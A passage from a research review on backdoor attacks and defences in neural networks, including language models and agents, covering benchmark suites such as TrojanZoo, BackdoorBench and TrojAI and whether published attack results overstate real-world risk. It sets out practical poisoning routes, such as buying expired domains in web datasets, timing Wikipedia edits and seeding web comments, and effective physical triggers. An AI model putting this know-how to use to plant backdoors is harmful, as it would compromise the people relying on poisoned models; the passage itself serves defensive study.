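The reply is strong against a search that works almost as well on clean models, as it did on CIFAR-10. It is weaker against the retraining result, because users often fine-tune downloaded models on data they haven't fully checked. A few poisoned samples in that data could restore the old backdoor without the attacker directly changing the weights, even if the same samples would do nothing to a clean model.

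One comparison would go a long way towards settling the dispute. A tester would apply the defence to a backdoored model and to a clean control model, then run the same search for new triggers on both, with the same limits on image changes and queries:

leftover effect = success on the defended backdoored model − success on the defended clean model

The clean model has to go through the defence as well, because fine-tuning or pruning may itself make a network easier or harder to fool. Zhu and colleagues compared their defended models with clean models that had not been through the defence, as did Min and colleagues, so neither study rules out this effect. Xu and colleagues put clean counterparts of their backdoored models through the defences, but they measured the loss of accuracy and did not search for new triggers.

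The tester would then retrain both defended models with increasing numbers of poisoned samples and record how many each needs to reach a set ASR, such as 50%. If the formerly backdoored model needs 5 and the clean one needs 50, the defence has left most of what the model learned from the backdoor in place. Repeating both tests over several seeds would show whether a difference exceeds chance. A clear difference would prove that part of the backdoor remains. If there is no clear difference, a stronger search might still find one, but the result would be much better evidence of removal than a low ASR on the original trigger.

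## Benchmark suites for backdoor attacks and defences

Most backdoor papers use different networks, attacks and settings, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark suite is a shared set of code, data and scoring rules meant to solve this problem. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built an early suite for image classifiers, *TrojanZoo*. They point out that researchers had tested two well-known attacks, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, with different trigger shapes, sizes and transparencies, and on different datasets and networks.

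### What has to stay the same

Such a difference can easily change a ranking, as one experiment by Pang and colleagues shows. They tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 with a nine-pixel trigger, first arranged as a 3×3 square and then scattered at random.

| Attack | ASR, square | ASR, scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 97.6% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| TrojanNN (trigger computed to excite chosen neurons) | 91.5% | 98.5% |
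| Latent Backdoor (built to survive fine-tuning) | 100% | 97.6% |
| IMC (trigger and network optimised together) | 100% | 94.5% |

BadNets moves from last place to joint second, and IMC from joint first to fourth. Comparing one paper's results for BadNets with a square to another's for IMC with scattered pixels would not fairly show which attack is stronger.

A suite has to fix other settings as well as trigger shape. The table gives an example for each, from TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench and the earlier comparison of repair scores.

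| What to fix | What can happen if it changes |
|---|---|
| Data | BadNets' ASR with a faint patch is 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100 |
| Network | WaNet and similar attacks generally do worse on VGG19 than on networks with residual connections |
| Training recipe | BadNets' ASR ranges from 21.6% to 72.4% with the way poisoned and clean images are mixed |
| Poison budget | The defence ABL isolates 500 suspicious images; in one attack, none are poisoned at a 5% rate and all are at 10% |
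| Trigger strength and shape | Scattering nine pixels raises BadNets' ASR by 25 points |
| Defence settings | NAD needs a strong setting to weaken Blended, but too strong a setting severely lowers clean accuracy |
| Scores | The same repair can score 0.98 on DER and 0.70 on RIR |

The training recipe is the easiest of these to overlook. Pang and colleagues compared three ways of giving poisoned images a weight of 1%. Adding some to every batch gave the highest ASR, 72.4%. Shuffling them into the whole dataset gave 59.3%, probably because some batches contained too few. Multiplying their loss by 0.01 gave 21.6%, because this shrinks their effect on each weight update to a hundredth.

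The notation also needs to be made consistent. In Chen and colleagues' formula for Blended, α is the weight of the trigger pattern, so a trigger with α = 0.2 is faint. Pang and colleagues call α transparency, and in their results a trigger with α = 0.8 is faint and one with α = 0 is solid. But their formula uses α as the weight of the pattern, which contradicts those results. Someone who copied an α from one paper into the other's code could easily test a much stronger or weaker trigger than intended.

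### TrojanZoo and the case for finer scores

TrojanZoo contains 8 attacks, 14 defences, 6 scores for attacks and 10 for defences. Pang and colleagues argue that ASR and the drop in clean accuracy are too coarse because an attacker can trade one for the other. They therefore varied the share of triggered images in training and plotted ASR against clean accuracy. For every attack, a small loss of clean accuracy came with a disproportionately large gain in ASR.

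They rescale both axes of each curve to run from 0 to 1, then summarise the curve by the area under it. The area describes the shape of the trade-off but not how high the ASR gets. An attack whose ASR climbs from 10% to 20% could have the same area as one that climbs from 10% to 100%.

Another of their scores is the average probability that the network gives the target label when an attack succeeds. It is meant to distinguish attacks with equal ASRs, but it can mislead if read alone. ESB, an attack that adds a trigger-detecting module to the network, had an ASR of 1.0% on CIFAR-100, no better than chance, but an average probability of 0.72. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, its ASR was 100% but its average probability was only 0.50.

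The suite is most useful for running the same attack against several kinds of defence, because which attack ranks as stealthier can depend on the defence. Neural Cleanse gives IMC an average anomaly index of 1.66, below the usual threshold of 2, and gives BadNets 3.08. STRIP checks inputs one at a time, mixing each with a clean image and flagging it if the network's prediction remains confident. At a false positive rate of 5%, it catches 99% of IMC's triggered images but only 7% of BadNets'. IMC's trigger is so dominant that it still determines the prediction after mixing.

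Adversarial retraining, which trains the network to resist small changes to its inputs, lowered ASR by at least 83 points for all eight attacks, but it also reduced clean accuracy by 10 to 11 points. Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an input, reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points but had almost no effect on any attack except ESB.

TrojanZoo covers only images and leaves out defences that clean the training data, because it assumes that the user receives a finished model. Its version of ImageNet has 10 classes instead of 1,000, so its results are weak evidence about large tasks.

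### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench began in 2022 with 8 attacks and 9 defences. By January 2024 Wu and colleagues had expanded it to 16 attacks and 27 defences, and later to 20 and 32. It provides the code for the whole process, from poisoning the data to scoring the repaired network, along with the poisoned data and trained models.

The main comparison does not include every method in the code. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates. Testing all 192 attack-defence pairs in all 80 settings would take 15,360 evaluations, and they report 11,492. Some combinations are impossible because clean-label attacks cannot reach a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, and three of the pruning defences need a type of layer that some networks lack.

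In their overview, which uses ResNet18 and a 5% poisoning rate, most defences lower ASR without a large loss of clean accuracy. Blended is the main exception among the classic attacks. Wu and colleagues call it a strong baseline but do not isolate the reason. A possible reason appears in their training records, where the loss on Blended's poisoned images usually fell faster than the loss on clean images. With a strong trigger and enough poisoned data, the network also forgot these poisoned images less often than clean ones.

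With BadNets, by contrast, the network learned poisoned images more slowly than clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the small patch often gets lost when the training program randomly alters images. Blended's pattern is harder to lose because it covers the whole image, so the network may learn a firmer link between the pattern and the target label, which a brief repair cannot easily break. Testing this would require varying how fast the network learns a trigger while keeping everything else the same.

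Most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three other datasets. Wu and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test defences on larger datasets, but the cause of the drop is unclear. Fine-tuning defences received 5% of the training data, or 25 clean images per class on Tiny ImageNet and 250 on CIFAR-10. Having so few images per class cannot fully explain the drop, because these defences also received 25 per class on CIFAR-100, where there was no similar drop.

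The way DER is calculated may also contribute to the lower scores on Tiny ImageNet. DER cannot exceed (1 + starting ASR) ÷ 2, so a perfect defence against an attack with an ASR of 60% scores 0.80. If some attacks started out weaker on Tiny ImageNet, defences would score lower there even if they removed every backdoor. Readers need the starting ASRs to tell whether a low score is due to a weak defence or a weak attack. The suite's leaderboard is meant to supply them.

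### TrojAI's sealed tests

Anyone can download BackdoorBench's models and tune a defence on them, whereas the US programme TrojAI kept most of its test models secret. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI to find out whether a buyer can detect a backdoor in a finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how it worked.

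Evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and their partners trained 19,264 models for a series of rounds, about half of them with backdoors. Each round had a task, such as classifying images or sorting text by sentiment, and up to three sets of models:

- Teams received the training models, with and without backdoors, to develop their detectors.
- NIST kept the test models and used them for the official scores.
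- NIST also kept holdout models, to check whether detectors had become too closely fitted to the test models.

Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, at most about once every 12 hours. NIST ran them on machines without network access, so teams could not examine the test models by hand, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could still learn from their scores by submitting repeated versions and keeping the changes that helped, so the holdout models were needed.

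The training sets shrank over time because the programme wanted detectors that would work with few examples.

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classification | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | None |
| October 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 | None |
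| October 2024 | Removal, large language models | 2 | 21 | None |

The evidence is therefore weakest for large language models, which attract the most interest at present. They made up only 194 of the 19,264 models, and none of the rounds that used them had a holdout set. If the 12 test models of April 2024 were split evenly between clean and backdoored models, a detector guessing at random would have about a 5% chance of an AUC above 0.8.

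### How TrojAI changed its scores

Each detector returned a probability p that a model had a backdoor. At first, the main score was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for backdoored models and −ln(1 − p) for clean ones, where lower is better. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes severely. Suppose a detector judges 20 models, always with 99.9% confidence, and is right about 18. Its cross-entropy is 0.69, the same as if it had answered 50% every time. Capping its confidence at 90% would improve the score to 0.33 without changing any of its verdicts.

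Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting them. The programme then switched to AUC, which doesn't measure calibration. This made the rounds a better test of detection. However, as with MNTD, a good AUC doesn't show that a buyer could use the detector on a single model.

For removal, Reese and colleagues used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before] × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

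Fidelity multiplies its two parts, so it avoids DER's worst flaw. The ruined network that classifies every input as a truck scores 0.60 on DER but 0.11 on fidelity, and an untouched network scores zero on fidelity. Fidelity does not measure whether triggered inputs get their correct labels back.

For language models, scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU replaced accuracy. A leaderboard snapshot from the October 2024 removal round shows that the averages need careful interpretation. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 but left an average ASR of 66%, at which the formula allows a fidelity of at most about 0.34.

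The numbers fit if the average also includes clean models and gives entries full credit for removing backdoors that those models never had. The MMLU averages imply that 12 of the 21 models were poisoned and 9 were clean. A team that changed nothing would then have scored 9 ÷ 21, or 0.43, and three of the seven entries were within 0.03 of that. Two others reduced MMLU accuracy to chance and still scored 0.22 and 0.30. Separate averages for poisoned and clean models would be much easier to interpret.

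### What TrojAI found

Two approaches to detection emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and worked best on small models when similar reference models were available, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, used by Neural Cleanse, works backwards from the model to find a pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

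Detectors that worked for one kind of data often failed for another, and adapting them took substantial work. No team found a way to be certain that a repaired model was clean. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an idea or a turn in a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. A clean model can look as if it has a backdoor if it often confuses two classes or if an adversarial patch easily fools it. Some models had also learned "natural trojans", shortcuts that nobody planted, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut, so it is debatable whether flagging it is a false alarm.

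To keep these cases apart, the evaluators made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. This gave a cleaner test of whether detectors find planted backdoors, but it probably also made the test easier than real screening, because many models that people download are less accurate and less robust and would set off more false alarms.

If many models are fine-tuned copies of one public model, a detector can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could to prevent this, but they lacked the resources to do so for large language models. Weight analysis therefore had an advantage in the large language model rounds that it would not have when the original model is unavailable.

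### Text, vision-language models and agents

Suites for other kinds of model are newer. In 2022, Cui and colleagues presented OpenBackdoor, a framework for backdoors in text. BackdoorLLM (2025) extends standardised testing to language models that write free text, where a suite must also define what counts as a successful attack. Wu and colleagues plan to add language models, speech models and image-generating diffusion models to BackdoorBench.

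*BackdoorMBTI* (2024) is a toolkit for evaluating defences on several types of data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers models that take both images and text, and standardises how researchers plant and score backdoors across several models, triggers and targets. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tests agents on tasks with many steps. It reports that attacks through an agent's tools and surroundings dominate when the agent acts on the results of its earlier steps, and that good performance on clean tasks does not imply robustness. A suite that checked only an agent's final answer could miss a backdoor that acts through a tool along the way.

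In *Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark that shares a code repository with BackdoorLLM, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) plant useful hidden behaviours in four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One trigger makes a model refuse harmful requests, and another makes it identify its owner. A backdoor that survives tampering counts as a success in this benchmark, but would count as a failure in suites for removal defences. Designers of detection suites will have to decide whether to class such a model as backdoored or clean.

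### Defaults, tuning and old baselines

Wu and colleagues found that most attacks and defences are sensitive to a few settings. For pruning defences such as ANP and CLP, the pruning threshold strongly affects both ASR and clean accuracy, while the results of ABL and I-BAU depend much less on their settings. Comparing methods at a suite's default settings therefore favours those that still work well when their settings are poorly chosen. This comparison is useful to someone who cannot tune a defence, but it does not show which defence works best after tuning.

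Wu and colleagues chose well-known or recent methods for BackdoorBench and left out those with too many settings or unstable results. This keeps the suite manageable, but it also means the suite never tests defences against attacks that are hard to reproduce. Baoyuan Wu, who leads the suite, co-wrote the papers behind seven of its 32 defences and the DER metric. People usually know the best settings for their own methods, so outside researchers should check the defaults, though the overlap is not evidence of bias.

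Researchers tune their methods to popular suites. TrojAI guarded against this with hidden models, but its attacks were fixed, and Pang and colleagues object that nobody could use it to test an attack designed for a particular detector. Yan and colleagues' tests showed that hidden models also did not make detectors robust to a change in how the attacker plants the backdoor.

Old attacks are a problem in a benchmark mainly when they are easy to defend against. BadNets and Blended both date from 2017, but only BadNets is easy. Testing a defence only on BadNets therefore shows little, while success against Blended is meaningful evidence despite the attack's age. Benchmarks still need newer attacks because the designers of current defences knew about BadNets and Blended and could prepare for them.

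Leaderboards go out of date. TrojAI's page shows when it was last updated and when results were submitted. Without a date, a reader cannot tell whether a method ranks first because it is the best or because nobody has entered a newer one.

### The case for flawed common settings

Supporters of suites can reply that separate papers have all of these faults and are harder to check. Each paper has its own defaults, its authors tune their own methods, and many papers use old attacks. The nine-pixel experiment supports this reply, since a change that would appear in few papers' summaries altered the ranking of five attacks.

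An error in a shared benchmark setting spreads to the papers that use it. The unfinished training schedule in BackdoorBench made several defences seem to improve clean accuracy, and those results then appeared in other papers. But researchers were able to find the error because the code was public and many papers used the same models. With 48 private training recipes, the same mistake in one of them would probably have gone unnoticed.

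A ranking from one benchmark suite may not hold in another. In TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues found ResNet the easiest of three network designs to attack and VGG the hardest, but in BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found the BadNets attack especially effective on VGG. Both results may be correct, because the suites use different versions of VGG and different triggers.

Researchers should test a new attack or defence on at least one common suite at its default settings, so that others can compare it. They should then vary the settings that matter most, such as the poisoning rate, trigger strength and network, and report where the ranking changes. If they tune their own method, they should give competing methods the same number of tuning runs.

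## Whether published results overstate the danger in practice

Benchmark suites compare attacks under conditions that researchers choose, and a sceptic can object that real conditions are harder for the attacker. On this view, researchers tune attacks to one training recipe, paste triggers onto test images with software, give attackers more access than they would normally have, and measure success before the filtering and further training that commercial models go through. If all four points hold, a published ASR of 99% is weak evidence about the risk to a real system.

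### Attacks tuned to one training recipe

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created four published attacks in their original settings, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Two of the attacks have no trigger and aim to get one particular image misclassified. The other two are backdoor attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack uses 500 poisoned images and a 3×3 patch. The hidden-trigger attack slightly alters 800 images so that the network represents them much as it represents triggered images, and its 8×8 patch appears only at test time.

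The table shows the results for the two backdoors. Each figure comes from about 100 trials with randomly drawn classes and images, so chance can move it by several points.

| What changed | Clean-label attack | Hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original settings) | 86% | 69% |
| Training images normalised and augmented | 1% | 11% |
| Victim's network is a ResNet-18 | 80% | 18% |
| Poisoned images differ by at most 8 brightness levels | 10% | 59% |
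| Network pretrained on a separate dataset | 2% | 25% |
| Attacker does not know the victim's network | 86% (already the case) | 2% |

Augmentation means randomly flipping and cropping the training images. Most developers of image classifiers do this anyway, so the second row most weakens the case that the two attacks are dangerous in practice. The last entry in the first row is uncertain because other parts of the paper imply that the hidden-trigger attack started at 59%, but the drops are large either way.

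Schwarzschild and colleagues also write that networks are much harder to poison when developers train them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, another rule for updating the weights. This difference cannot explain the drops in the table, because both backdoors' original settings already used SGD. For the two attacks without triggers, switching from Adam to SGD on normalised and augmented images raised the success of one from 42% to 51% and lowered that of the other from 37% to 12%.

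Success rates varied with dataset size even when the poisoning rate stayed at 1%. The clean-label attack succeeded in 4% of trials with 200 poisoned images out of 20,000, and in 92% with 500 out of 50,000. The success rate of one of the attacks without triggers fell from 100% with 5 poisoned images out of 500 to 26% with 500 out of 50,000. Replacing the pattern on the clean-label attack's patch with the other backdoor's pattern, at the same size, reduced its success rate from 86% to 2%.

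These results support the view that published results overstate the danger, but only for one kind of attack. Both attacks keep the labels correct and limit how much each poisoned image may change, which makes their backdoors harder to implant than a plain patch with a false label. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test BadNets, which still works in BackdoorBench even though that benchmark also randomly alters images during training.

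For their 2023 experiments on dirty-label attacks, Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored networks, nearly all with coloured patches. Trigger size affected success more than the poisoning rate did, and AlexNet, an older network, resisted the attacks better than three others. They also listed the settings used in earlier papers, where poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 50% of the training data and one patch covered a quarter of the image. A high ASR obtained with a high poisoning rate or a large patch overstates what a cautious attacker could achieve.

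Attackers can also prepare for a training setup they don't know. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests of an attack without a trigger, the attacker could alter 250 of 2,500 images. Alterations designed using a single network worked on unfamiliar networks in 17% of trials, compared with 69% for those designed using several. An attack that fails after one change of settings may therefore succeed with a better design.

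### Triggers as physical objects

An attacker who has to walk past a camera cannot put a trigger in exactly the same place every time, as a tester can when pasting a white square onto an image file. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that attacks trained on a fixed trigger become far less effective when its position or appearance changes at test time, and concluded that such attacks are much weaker in the physical world.

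A trigger that varies during training may not have this weakness. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects that served as triggers. They used the photographs to adapt three face-recognition networks. A quarter of the training images showed someone with the trigger object and were labelled as the target person. The table gives the ASR, averaged over ten target people.

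| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers, although on DenseNet the white tape fell short of the paper's stated level of 90%. The backdoors affected normal behaviour more than Wenger and colleagues suggest. Clean accuracy was 99% to 100% without a backdoor, but it was 90% on two of the networks when the trigger was the dot stickers, and 63% on DenseNet when it was the earrings.

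The earrings failed because people wear them at the edge of the face, and face-recognition networks rely mostly on the middle. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, moving the trigger off the face lowered the ASR from 99% to 69% for the earrings, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. An attacker therefore has to choose an object that covers a part of the face the network already uses.

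Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photos did little to stop the larger triggers. For sunglasses and bandanas, the attacker also did not need training photos of people wearing the real objects. Digitally added ones were a fair substitute, and networks trained on them also responded to people wearing real ones.

The dataset was so small that the seemingly unrealistic poisoning rate of 25% amounts to about 143 photos, roughly as many as in the CIFAR-10 example with the white square. Training used 80% of the 535 clean photos, and the poisoned photos made up a quarter of the full training set. In a harder test, the attacker contributed pictures of only 10 of the 75 people the network had to recognise. ASR was still between 97% and 100% for four objects, but fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

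The study shows that a network can learn a physical trigger under varied conditions. But the test photos came from the same collection as the poisoned ones, with the same ten people and the same phone, so the study doesn't show how well the trigger would work years later on another camera.

In a more recent test using video, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, attacked programs that locate and label objects in a scene. Their trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. They expected this arrangement of two objects to survive changes in lighting and angle better than a colour or pattern. They changed labels in 1,779 of 118,287 training images, or 1.5%, without altering any pixels. The program then either labelled the person a stop sign or failed to detect them.

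They report an ASR above 98% on six videos with varying light, angles and distances of 1 to 17 metres, and above 95% on three more in which the arrangement kept changing. The nine videos contain 17,100 frames, which is less than five minutes of film at 60 frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the videos provide far fewer than 17,100 independent observations. The trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because any pedestrian under an umbrella could activate the backdoor.

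The physical tests weaken the sceptic's second point. Digital pasting overstates the success of small triggers in a fixed position, but large everyday objects can work almost as well in front of a camera as they do when pasted in.

### How much access an attacker has

Researchers can easily simulate an attacker who freely edits a training set, but such attackers are sometimes rare in practice. The gap between simulation and practice is especially wide in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to selected devices, each device computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful updates.

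In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues compared the assumptions in earlier studies with what they consider practical for systems that run on phones.

| | Earlier studies | Practical range |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in total | 50 to 100 | Thousands to billions |
| Devices chosen per round | All | A small fraction |
| Share the attacker controls by changing local data | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% |
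| Share the attacker controls by breaking into devices | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |

Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate a price of 25 dollars per device, so buying that many would cost over 6 billion dollars, compared with 2.5 million dollars for 0.01% of installations. They add that someone with so many compromised phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

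Within the practical range, attacks did limited damage. When 0.1% of devices had poisoned data and the server used a plain average, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. When the attacker broke into 0.01% of devices and altered their updates, accuracy fell to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on a set of handwritten characters. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust, which is generous given a ten-point loss from so few devices. Their case is stronger for systems with simple defences, where even 1% of compromised devices usually lowered accuracy by less than one point.

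However, the experiments test attacks that try to lower accuracy on all inputs, not backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe lowering accuracy on all inputs as the harder task. Updates from honest devices keep correcting that damage because the devices' own data show the errors. Few honest devices have data containing a secret trigger, so their updates are less likely to correct a backdoor. The realistic shares of compromised devices apply to both kinds of attack, but the reassuring accuracy figures may not apply to backdoors.

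Later work on backdoors in federated learning suggests other ways that published results may overstate the danger. According to the benchmark paper *BackFed* (2025), studies differ in how many attackers they include, how much data each one poisons and how the server selects them. Some let all the attackers take part in every round for a period, which random selection would rarely allow. *BackFed* also reports an error in the published code for an attack called 3DFed. The error seriously weakened the defence that the attack was meant to beat, which would make the attack look stronger than it is.

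*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) addresses the selection problem by testing six backdoor attacks under both ideal and practical conditions. In the practical setting, the server selects malicious and honest devices by the same random process, and attackers cannot see honest updates that a real system would hide. The tests use poison ratios from 1% to 10%. If these are shares of devices, even the lowest is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

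### The price of a place in a web dataset

Attackers can reach public web data much more easily than a billion phones. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image datasets that consist of a list of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the dataset's release. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys them can replace the images that later users download from them.

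At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control over at least 0.01% of the images in the LAION-400M dataset for 60 dollars. That is roughly 41,000 of its about 408 million images, far more than most attacks in the literature use. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests to those domains, without serving any poisoned images. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

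The owner of a domain can change an image but not its caption, so "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also tested whether this limited control is enough for an attack. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases, and a second version, which made a safety filter reject a chosen image, worked in over 90%. Neither version used a trigger, so these are not backdoor success rates, but they show that an attacker with very little money can influence a large model without controlling the labels.

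Crowdsourced text such as Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on periodic copies of it. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but Carlini and colleagues found the copying schedule so predictable that an attacker could time a false edit to enter a permanent copy before an editor removed it.

To guard against expired domains, dataset publishers can provide a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each image, so that users can reject any file that has changed. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets have adopted their recommended checks, and they also supplied a patch for the most popular downloading program. But three large datasets released after their warning had no hashes, and LAION's hashes covered only the address and caption, not the image itself. Strict checks also reject images that a website has merely resized or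 compressed, so developers have a reason not to use them.

The evidence on phones and web data is consistent because realistic access differs between systems. An attacker may realistically control only one in ten thousand phones in one system, but tens of thousands of images in a web dataset for 60 dollars. A paper's threat model is therefore realistic if the attacker controls 0.01% of a web dataset, but unrealistic if the attacker controls a quarter of all phones.

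### Filtering and further training

Text from the web passes through several filters before developers train on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it as comments on web pages. Over all stages from the page to the finished corpus, the chance is 0.13% per page. To get n poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would therefore need

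pages = n ÷ 0.0013

An attacker would have to post on about 192,000 pages to place the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The study describes this as feasible with automated commenting and gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages. The same formula suggests that a more demanding attack would be much harder. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 documents in several of their tests of malicious commands, often with little success, and placing that many would require posting on about 38 million pages.

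Filtering thus makes an attack considerably harder, but it does not target poison specifically. About 7.2% of the natural comments captured by the crawler survive the filters, and replacing them with adversarial text made no significant difference to that rate. The filters remove text they score as low quality, so well-written poison can pass as easily as a genuine comment. The 0.13% figure is an estimate built up from separate stages, so an actual attempt could do better or worse.

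Some people are already trying to get bad data into training sets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identifies 151 actions involving data poisoning and 64 involving "tarpits", which trap web crawlers in useless pages. It traces the output of such tools into Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to build several major text datasets. In 11 of the online threads it examines, people claim that the output gets past the filters, while in 16 they expect the filters to remove it. The tools are meant to spoil models in general, and their use does not show that anyone has planted a working backdoor.

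Developers also train a finished language model further on conversations and tasks. Experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues showed that this training can weaken a backdoor or make it more active. A score taken right after poisoning can therefore be too high or too low.

### Reasons why scores may understate the danger

The method in an attack paper is usually fixed, but a real attacker can keep changing it until it works and can ignore targets that are hard to reach. If only one company in a hundred downloads a dataset without checking hashes, an average over all companies makes the attack look ineffective, even though it works on the one company that matters to the attacker.

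The evidence for defences is also weaker than it looks, since most papers test them on small datasets and old attacks. The problem is evident with physical triggers, six of which Wenger and colleagues used to test four detectors on their face-recognition networks, excluding the earrings.

| Detector | What it checks | Share caught, by trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Models | 0% to 60% |
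| Spectral Signatures | Training images | 41% to 45% |
| Activation Clustering | Training images | 41% to 54% |
| STRIP | Inputs in use | 11% to 41% |

Neural Cleanse missed every network with a bandana or tattoo trigger. Activation Clustering did worse than chance, because it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images. Removing the images that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the network lowered the ASR by less than two points. Wenger and colleagues explain that these methods rely on triggered and clean images producing different activity inside the network. Sunglasses and bandanas are ordinary objects, so the network may represent them much like other things people wear.

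The high poisoning rate may have contributed to the failures, since a method that looks for rare outliers will work poorly when a quarter of the data is poisoned. Even so, a detector's success at finding backdoors triggered by a white square is poor evidence that it would find one triggered by sunglasses.

ASR also doesn't measure how much harm each success can do, so the same score can overstate the danger in one system and understate it in another. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the harm depends on the whole system around a model. A backdoored model on a computer with no network connection cannot send data anywhere, even if its trigger works every time. But an agent with access to a company's files, passwords and backups can do serious damage even if its backdoor works only occasionally.

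### What a lack of reported cases can show

A sceptic might argue that if backdoors were a serious practical threat, someone would have found one in use by now. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had exploited expired domains by searching for domains whose owners and images had both changed. In a dataset for which they had the original images, only one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and its new owner was just showing advertisements.

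The search of LAION-400M found no match, but it included only a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed image, or about one in a thousand. It also covered only one method of poisoning, so it would have missed an attacker who posted images on a website they already owned.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of a complete attack in which a dormant instruction spreads to many agents, a later message activates it, and the agents cause widespread destruction. Most of the individual steps have worked in laboratories, and some have occurred separately in real incidents. The finding covers only the full sequence, so it does not rule out backdoors in deployed models, and a backdoor in a single model could do harm without spreading to other agents.

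Matsuoka also separates backdoors in a model's weights from instructions hidden in an agent's memory, malicious plug-ins and ordinary malware in a model's files. All of these can leave the same traces, such as a stolen file, so an incident report that mentions a "backdoored AI system" may not involve the attacks that ASR measures. Similarly, a researcher who poisons a public model and publishes the result has shown that the attack works, but not that the original developer's release was unsafe.

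A lack of reports is more reassuring when backdoors are more likely to be discovered and reported. Suppose 20 deployed models contain backdoors. If each backdoor has a 50% chance of being publicly reported, the chance of no reports at all is about one in a million. If each has a 5% chance, it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The 5% chance may be closer to reality for large language models, since TrojAI's evaluators still regard detecting backdoors in them as an unsolved problem.

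A systematic search would be better evidence. If a detector that catches 80% of backdoors checked 300 randomly chosen deployed models and found none, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.2% of such models have a backdoor. That conclusion holds only if the detector catches real attackers' backdoors as reliably as those that researchers plant to test it.
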